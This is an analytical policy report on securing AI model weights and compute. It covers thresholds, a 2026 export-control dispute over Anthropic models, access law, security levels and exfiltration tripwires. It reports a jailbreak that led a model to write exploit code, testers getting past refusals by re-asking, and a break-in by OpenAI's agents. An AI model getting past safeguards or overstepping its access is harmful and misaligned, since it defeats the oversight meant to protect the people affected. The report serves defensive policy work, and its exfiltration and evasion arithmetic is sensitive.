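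The same remedy works for data. The 50-gigabyte daily budget in the earlier example would let a thief take two terabytes in 40 days if there were no other traffic. Adding a limit of 200 gigabytes in any 30 days would extend this to about 300 days, by which time newer models would probably have made the stolen one less valuable. However, legitimate traffic also adds up over 30 days, so the lower limit will cause more false alarms unless the store normally has very little traffic.

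Computing power can also be split across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each carry out one large training run together. A rule that exempts small data centres would then exempt these sites, even though together they work as a large one. They suggest limiting how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside, so that the group could still answer text questions efficiently but not take part efficiently in a shared training run.

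What a given quantity makes possible can also change while the threshold stays the same. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms in both the 2001 and the 2022 edition of the glossary, and the physics of fission did not change in between. By contrast, the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, by the estimate given earlier. If that rate continued, $10^{26}$ FLOP would achieve after three years what took about $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP at the start. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if there were significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training.

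Gaming a measure means deliberately changing how it relates to the danger. Among the challenges of setting thresholds, Schuett and colleagues list Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to influence it. Nuclear accounting has detailed terms for this. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), a plant's operator removes material and relies on normal measurement error to hide the loss. "MUF tuners" are entries, such as discarded waste, that operators can use to set the unexplained difference to any figure they like if nobody verifies the entries.

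An operator could hide missing chips in similar ways. It could record working chips as broken and scrapped, so an inspector should ask to see the broken ones. It could also borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection, or fill the racks with cheaper ones, so the inspector should check serial numbers and visit related sites at the same time. Poor records also help an operator hide something. The IAEA therefore compares a plant's measurement uncertainty with international standards and doesn't simply blame a large unexplained difference on bad instruments.

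### Fixed, revised and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is predictable, and companies can design their systems around it. It works poorly for amounts of compute, which lose their meaning as technology improves, but well for rules about acts, such as requiring two approvals for each copy, which lose little of theirs.

Periodic revision can correct for drift, but only at intervals. At the same eight-month pace, a fixed amount of compute can do what took about 2.8 times as much a year earlier. A regulator that reviews the threshold annually could therefore set it at about a third of the amount it considers dangerous. The lower threshold would catch more harmless activity just after each review, and the safety margin would run out if the next review came late.

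Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the risk it is meant to address. Belfield describes the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold as intended to rise, so that it applies to only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the worry is a rival state gaining an advantage, since an old model gives little advantage. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the compute needed to produce a model with that ability falls over time. A single compute threshold therefore can't address both risks.

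A relative threshold moves with the frontier. For example, a rule might apply to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Belfield puts GPT-4 at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and considers a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP possible by 2030. If that run took place, the threshold would be $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, a thousand times the compute used for GPT-4, and the rule would exclude every model below that, however capable. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which a developer or a state may keep secret. In addition, one company's decision to train a bigger model could suddenly end the protection of another company's model.

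Regulators could address both worries by covering any model that meets either of two thresholds, one that moves with the frontier and one that they lower as dangerous abilities become cheaper to train. The number of covered models would then grow every year, and guarding some of them would do little good once equally capable models were free to download.

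## What counts as an unauthorised transfer

An unauthorised transfer occurs when weights or compute pass to someone without the permission that the owner, a contract or the law requires. Theft of a weights file clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether using a model over the internet counts, since the user never receives the file. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreigner used a model this way, but lawyers doubt that such use is a transfer.

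### Holding, running and querying a model

A party possesses a model if it holds a copy of the weights file. It can run the model if it can start a copy and control how that copy operates, including which safeguards stay on. It can query the model if it can send questions to a copy run by someone else and read the answers.

Having a copy of a model's weights is different from being able to run the model. A storage company with an encrypted backup has the file but can't run the model without the key. An engineer whose login lets her start copies on her employer's servers can run the model without having a file of her own. Most customers can only query the model, through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's software.

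A model's owner can usually end a customer's query access but can't take back a copied weights file. When Anthropic switched off two models on 12 June, its customers lost access within hours but kept the answers they had already received. Those answers might include working attack code, and a large enough set of them could be used for distillation.

Query access can also spread further than the developer knows. A customer may have built a model into its coding tools, sales platform or automated agents (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The customer's staff and contractors then use the model without logging in to it, and the developer sees only the customer's account.

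### The owner, the contract and the law

A transfer can go against the owner's will, break a contract or break the law, and any of these can happen without the other two.

Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* describes a dispute in which the law was the only obstacle to continued access. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada. If Anthropic had kept serving those developers after the order of 12 June, it would have breached the order without going against its own wishes or its agreement with Legion.

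A transfer can breach a contract even when the owner of the weights wants it and no statute forbids it. For example, a developer might promise an investor to keep its weights in the investor's data centres, then give a copy to a rival cloud company in the same country.

A government can also require access that the owner would rather refuse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. A developer that complies reluctantly breaks no law, and it breaks no contract if its contracts allow for legal orders. This transfer is authorised under the definition above, because the law doesn't require the owner's consent.

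An outsider has trouble checking a transfer against the owner's wishes, the contract or the law. Nobody can observe what an owner wants, and most contracts are confidential. The law is normally public, but the order to Anthropic came in a private letter.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

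Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and that Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, plus any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices.

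BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, uses "is informed" letters like this one to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

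Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in an analysis on Mondaq (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

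*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used the first power before. The second power concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. The company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't tell whether it was crossing the red line the order had set. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

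On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter didn't mention Fable, which is the same model with more safeguards (Fortune, 2026). A foreign engineer at Anthropic could apparently now work on Mythos without a licence, but not on Fable. The controls applied to named products, regardless of which weights a person could access.

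A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

### Why the government acted

The government didn't publish its evidence, so its reasons must be inferred from leaked letters, officials' remarks and Anthropic's account. In his letter, Lutnick expressed a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he apparently gave no facts to support it. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed it and that letters of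 this kind don't need such a review.

The immediate cause is better established. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic gave more detail than Sacks and named the models, but it ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

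*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further reason for the limits, citing one unnamed person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was or how it got in, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If the claim is true, the group may only have queried the model, since nothing in the article suggests that it took the weights.

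Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives made a related complaint in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether other available models had the same capability and what criteria would end the restriction.

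*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence as an incremental-risk argument that controlling a model achieves little if an adversary can get the same help elsewhere. The opposing argument is that nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government shouldn't wait for proof that the capability is new. This seems right for weights but is weaker for queries, because the developer can cut off access once the danger becomes clear, though by then someone may already have the attack code.

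### Whether access is an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether answering someone's prompt counts as releasing the model to them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling such access an export would stretch the word considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item, or potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release, because the technology may stay hidden. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls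 to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that a user who can distil a model has in effect received it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, which a computer executes. The law doesn't treat object code as a release even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it.

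Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position plausible on its face and distinguishes three things it might be trying to control. Weights are the easiest to fit into existing law, but a control on them wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Individual answers might also qualify, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could be such information. Controlling all access to the running model is the hardest to justify, and the government would have to show that the filters meant to block dangerous answers don't work. The June letter named the models themselves, so the theory about individual answers doesn't fit it well.

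Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He evidently thought the power could be used again.

### Six hard cases

**A foreign employee opens the weights at headquarters.** Suppose a Canadian engineer does this on a company machine in San Francisco. Her employer and her contract allow it, and nothing leaves the building. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, staff access to weights is probably a release under export controls, so her employer would need a licence if weights were a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. She would learn almost nothing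 from reading a trillion numbers on a screen. The security risk depends on whether her login lets her copy the weights, and an American colleague with the same login could do just as much damage.

**A cloud company hosts the weights.** Anthropic sells Fable through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A host that holds a copy of the weights on its own machines has received an authorised transfer, but only to run the model for customers. If the host's AI researchers then copied the file to improve their own model, that transfer between teams would be unauthorised even if the file never left the company's network. The permission therefore has to specify a purpose and a team as well as a company.

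**An outside evaluator gets deep access.** At the middle of the three access levels that Hurel and colleagues describe, an evaluator can fine-tune a model through the developer's systems, and so might weaken its safeguards without holding the weights. The developer can still shut down the fine-tuned version. Current rules don't make clear how much access is proper. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Access also becomes unauthorised if it continues after the evaluator's contract ends, even though the weights haven't moved.

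**A restricted company's subsidiary buys access in Singapore.** The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely having ties to the Chinese military. According to an Atlantic Council analysis from summer 2026, the sales were lawful because the list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and export law didn't cover the subsidiaries' use of AI services. Whether access was permitted therefore depended on each seller's rules. Google allowed use in Singapore and Hong Kong but banned distillation. OpenAI served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its protections, and later suspended API users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic limited access in China and Hong Kong, and had reportedly acted against distillation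 through Singapore subsidiaries.

To enforce a rule against serving such subsidiaries, an inspector would have to find out who really controls each customer. The Atlantic Council's research on spyware suggests that this would be difficult, because vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape export controls. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners.

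**A developer secretly gives its weights to a government.** The owner has consented. The law may well allow the transfer if the government is the developer's own, but export rules may require a licence if it is foreign. An executive order of June 2026 invites American developers to let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, and RUSI points out that the threshold for deciding which models qualify is classified. The government can examine a model without receiving its weights, but outsiders have no way to confirm whether it has received them. A definition based on the owner's permission would class the secret transfer as authorised, however dangerous the recipient.

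**A merger changes the owner.** When a company buys an AI developer, the weights stay on the same servers with the same engineers, but someone else's permission now counts. If the buyer is foreign, the developer is still incorporated in the United States and so is apparently not a foreign person. The export rule would apply only once the parent company obtained the weights, although the parent could order the developer to run the model for it on the day of the purchase.

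### A line that an outsider could check

The location of a copy is a more promising basis for a red line than the owner's will, the users' nationality or the recipient's intentions, which an inspector can't observe. A rule could ban any usable copy of a covered model's weights at a site, or in the hands of an organisation, that is not on a regulator's register. Each entry would give the site, the holder and its owner, the purpose of the copy and the date permission ends, and the regulator would have to approve the entry before the copy was made. A key that unlocks an encrypted copy would count as a copy.

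| Case | When it would cross this line |
|---|---|
| Foreign employee | If she takes a copy to an unregistered machine; working at a registered site is allowed |
| Cloud host | If it copies the weights to an unregistered site or uses them for another purpose |
| Outside evaluator | If it holds a copy without an entry, or after the entry expires |
| Singapore subsidiary | If it receives weights without an entry; querying is outside the rule |
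| Secret gift to a government | As soon as the government holds an unregistered copy, even if the developer agreed |
| Merger | If the new owner keeps the weights without a new approval |

An inspector could compare the register with what is on the servers at each listed site and with the developer's log of copies. It would be harder to spot weights being used for another purpose than a copy in the wrong place, and the inspector would be unlikely to find a copy at a secret site. But if one did turn up, it would clearly be a violation, whereas in June the parties couldn't agree on whether there had been anything to prevent. The rule would also have a stronger legal basis than the June letter, because export law fits weights better than it fits any other part of a model.

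The rule would not cover the jailbreak that worried officials in June, because no weights moved. Query access needs separate controls, such as customer checks and tripwires for suspicious use, which a developer can tighten or reverse from one day to the next. A secret gift of weights to a government is the hardest case to enforce against, because that government may also keep the register. An inspector from outside that government would need to see the entries.

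## Which models' weights should be covered

A ban on unregistered copies of weights needs a rule for which models it covers. Covering every model would be pointless, because thousands are already free to download. A regulator could cover models trained with a lot of compute, models that can do something dangerous, or models that are better than any available for download.

### Models trained with a lot of compute

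In January 2025, the United States chose training compute as the test for which models' weights to control. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created export-control category 4E091 for model weights. It applied to models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have presumed denial unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad on American-controlled chips.

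Permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries were exempt, so the Canadian engineer who opens the weights in San Francisco would have needed no licence. A company from a listed country could also keep weights in most other countries, though not in China, if the facility met certain security conditions. One condition was that any interface through which the weights could leave in six months or less, at its normal rate, had to be narrow, for example one that only answers prompts. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 11 gigabytes a day, so the 50-gigabyte daily budget in the earlier example would have been too high for a general-purpose connection.

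The rule did not control published weights, and its data-centre guidelines state that they do not prevent intentional publication. It also excluded some closed models, apparently so that BIS would not control a closed model that was no better than an open one. The exclusion applied to any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Because this test compares training compute rather than the models themselves, a developer that trained a closed model inefficiently could need a licence even if the model was worse than the best open one.

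Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, show how much this matters. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates models' training compute where it can.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
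| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

If these figures are right, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher. Epoch calls the compute estimates for both models speculative, and GPT-5 would cross the threshold if its true figure were about 50% higher than estimated. The comparison between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is more reliable, because Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute for roughly the same score, and even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. The exclusion would probably not have exempted Grok 4 even after Kimi K2.5 came out. If the operations "needed" are those that Kimi's developer used, Grok 4's training took far more.

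The rule never took practical effect. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it and a year for the storage conditions. The 120 days ran out on 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It did not formally do so until November 2026, in the same document as the new rule on remote access. WilmerHale notes that this document takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. The rescission leaves American export rules without a category specifically for model weights.

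### Models that can do something dangerous

AI developers mostly base their security for a model's weights on what the model can do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 published company policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and 11 included measures to secure weights. The thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons look similar, but the companies measure that help against different baselines.

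| Policy | What the model can do at the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Not specified in the threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" level | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

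OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines, so a model stays above the threshold even if a newly released open-weight model gives the same help. Meta instead considers how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which seems to let the threshold loosen as other tools improve. A fixed baseline can require a developer to spend heavily on protecting weights that would give a thief little more than he could already download. Meta's approach avoids that waste, but it allows each company to justify lighter protection by pointing to what another company has already released.

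Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing a threshold meant moving to a stronger security standard. That version, from May 2025, also narrowed the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Its main chapters cover a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and its notes on the ASL levels are in an appendix. The policy appears to rely less on fixed levels and more on case-by-case argument, which makes it harder for an outsider to say when the company must strengthen its security.

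OpenAI has kept named capability levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an ailabwatch commentary on version 2, reports that the "High" level triggers security controls in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. The company promises to have these controls in place during development, which is the right time because a thief can take weights long before release.

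The level above High is "Critical", for capabilities that create a new kind of severe threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at this level during development, whatever the plans for release, but ailabwatch points out that it didn't specify which ones. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing another version of the framework at the time.

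Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets them for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A thief might prefer a model that speeds up AI research to one that helps with weapons, because he could use it to build the next model.

### How much protection a covered model needs

How hard a covered model should be to steal is a separate question. The usual scale comes from RAND, which in 2024 defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

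| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations when the theft is a top priority |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers estimated how feasible each of the 38 attacks would be for each class of attacker. The jump to SL5 is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. Its first revision came out only in 2026, so no developer could have certified itself against a detailed SL5 standard before then.

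The security level a model needs depends on who would want it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguished a model that helps people with basic technical training make weapons from one that substantially helps a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. SL3 might be enough to keep out a terrorist group, which would want the first model. A state would want the second, and only SL4 and SL5 are designed to stop a capable state. However, a state might also steal the first model and then lose control of its copy.

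Public evidence of the security levels developers have reached is poor. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies do not state their levels and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard gives a rough indication for one company. Since the standard excluded sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could have met it in full without reaching SL3 against them. Neither source shows how well a company would withstand an actual attack. A regulator that required SL4 for covered models today would have no public record of which developers complied.

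### Models better than anything free to download

Stealing a model makes little sense if an equally good one is free. A relative rule would therefore cover only models more capable than the best open-weight model, and a model would lose coverage once an open one matched it. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that since January the best open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

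OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. If the average lag applied, a thief who copied its weights that day would have had an advantage until about late August. A thief who copied out 50 gigabytes a day, as in the earlier example, would have needed 40 days for a two-terabyte file and lost a third of that advantage before he could run the model. A thief who stole the weights in July would have had an advantage for about a month. But developers use models internally before release, so a theft during that period could bring a longer lead.

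Four months is probably too short for many individual models, because an average lag can be shorter than the lead of a model that was a large step forward when it came out. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 was still nearly two points behind in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 with a score of 151.6 when it was released on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5. The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months, because OpenAI itself took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which scores about 8 points higher.

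Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag almost twice as far behind closed ones on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models can run them badly.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are a little longer for cyberattacks than Epoch's general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven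 months older. The American government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. However, AISI warned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

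A stolen model would then keep its lead over openly available models for between four and nine months. That is short for a state planning for the next decade, but long enough for a criminal to do a lot of damage. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare before the abilities become available without safeguards.

However, a relative rule is hard to administer. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap, even though the central scores are almost 7 points apart. Some of that uncertainty may affect both scores equally, which would make the comparison firmer than the ranges suggest. Still, a company facing penalties could reasonably dispute which model was better. The rule would also let Moonshot or Z.ai decide, by publishing a model in China, when an American developer may stop guarding its own.

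### Whether the owner may publish

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including potential thieves, so a rule against theft has to be consistent with some position on open release. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

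Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked its reverse engineering as if it were an attack. AISI lists other benefits of open models: people can run them privately and adapt them, their developers can't change or withdraw them later, and some safety research needs the weights.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, just as it cannot recall a stolen one. This makes open models dependable but also dangerous. AISI's testers met few obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but they got past that by asking again a few times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the letter signatories' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides' positions fit their commercial interests, since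 Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders or attackers can use a new ability faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch's October research offers some support for Papadatos. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner, but much other software takes far longer to update.

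If owners may publish any model they like, a red line for weights mostly protects their choice not to. The relative rule fits this case well, because once someone publishes an equal model, there is little left to protect except property. If some abilities are too dangerous to publish, the line has to be a capability threshold that also binds the owner, since it would make little sense to prosecute a thief for releasing a file that its owner could lawfully publish. American practice is closer to letting owners publish. The Diffusion Rule exempted publication, and according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models so far. A regulator could also require a delay of some months before a dangerous model is published, so that defenders with access to it could prepare.

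### A small model that is good at hacking

Suppose a start-up trains a closed model with 30 billion parameters that is much better at breaking into computers than any open model but mediocre at everything else. The training takes $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. At full speed, that would take 78 days on 757 H100s, the most that a restricted customer could rent without a licence under the November rule. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware lag the frontier by a year or less.

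The Diffusion Rule would not have covered this model, which fell below the rule's threshold by a factor of 20. A regulator could lower the threshold to $10^{24}$, but that would also cover GPT-4, a 2023 model far behind current open ones.

A capability threshold for cyberattacks would cover the model if somebody tested it. The 12 companies with published policies are mostly large, and a start-up may have neither a policy nor the staff to run good tests. Under a relative rule, coverage would depend on the benchmark. The model would not be covered if the rule used a general index like the ECI, because it would score below the best open models, but it would be covered under an index of cyber skills alone, perhaps for six or seven months.

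Guarding it would be difficult even then. At 8 bits per parameter, the file is 30 gigabytes, so a thief could send it out in one day without exceeding the 50-gigabyte budget. Its training method might be worth as much as the file, because anyone who learned it could repeat the training with several hundred chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to obtain such methods.

The most workable rule seems to be a capability threshold for each kind of danger, with compute used only to decide who has to test. Anyone who trained a model with more than, say, $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to run a standard cyber test, and only a model that scored above the capability threshold would need a register entry and strong security. The compute threshold could be low, because the developer of a harmless model would only have to run the test. A model could stop being covered once an open model matched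 its score on the same test, unless the law also restricted publication. The compute count would have to include the training of any earlier model that the developer started from. Otherwise a start-up could fine-tune Kimi K2.5 for hacking with very little compute of its own and never have to test the result.

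## Noticing that weights are leaving a developer

A developer can protect its weights carefully and still not notice when someone gets past its security. To notice in time, it needs event tripwires that go off before the weights are fully copied. The main kinds are as follows.

| Tripwire | What it observes | When it goes off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limit | Data leaving the place that holds the weights | When the flow passes a set rate or total | A copy on a portable drive; a small file |
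| Two approvals | Requests to open the weights | When someone tries without a second person's consent | Two people acting together; a careless approver |
| Read log | Every opening of the weight files | When a read matches no approved request | Reads on machines outside the log |
| Decoy file | Reads of a fake file that nobody needs | At the first read | A thief who knows which file is real |
| Staff alerts | How people use their access | When someone departs from their usual pattern | A thief whose job is to handle weights |
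| Fingerprint | A model that turns up elsewhere | After the theft | A copy that someone uses in secret |

### Limits on outbound traffic

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one at a gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes about 9 days.

| Rate | 30 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
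| 100 megabits a second | 40 minutes | 22 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 6.7 hours | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 2.8 days | 93 days | 185 days |

The bottom right figure is close to the six months that the AI Diffusion Rule would have used as its standard for weights stored abroad. The 30-gigabyte column represents the small hacking model from the earlier example, which would be fully transferred in under three days even at the lowest rate.

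A traffic limit mostly buys time for the people who respond. If they need a time $T$ to notice a flow and cut it off, a thief can't get the whole of a file of size $S$ as long as the permitted rate $R$ satisfies

$$R < \frac{S}{T}$$

With three days to respond, the limit is about 62 megabits a second for a two-terabyte file and just under 1 megabit a second for 30 gigabytes. A sensible developer would set the limit well below these figures, so that a thief does not already have nearly all of the file when the alarm comes.

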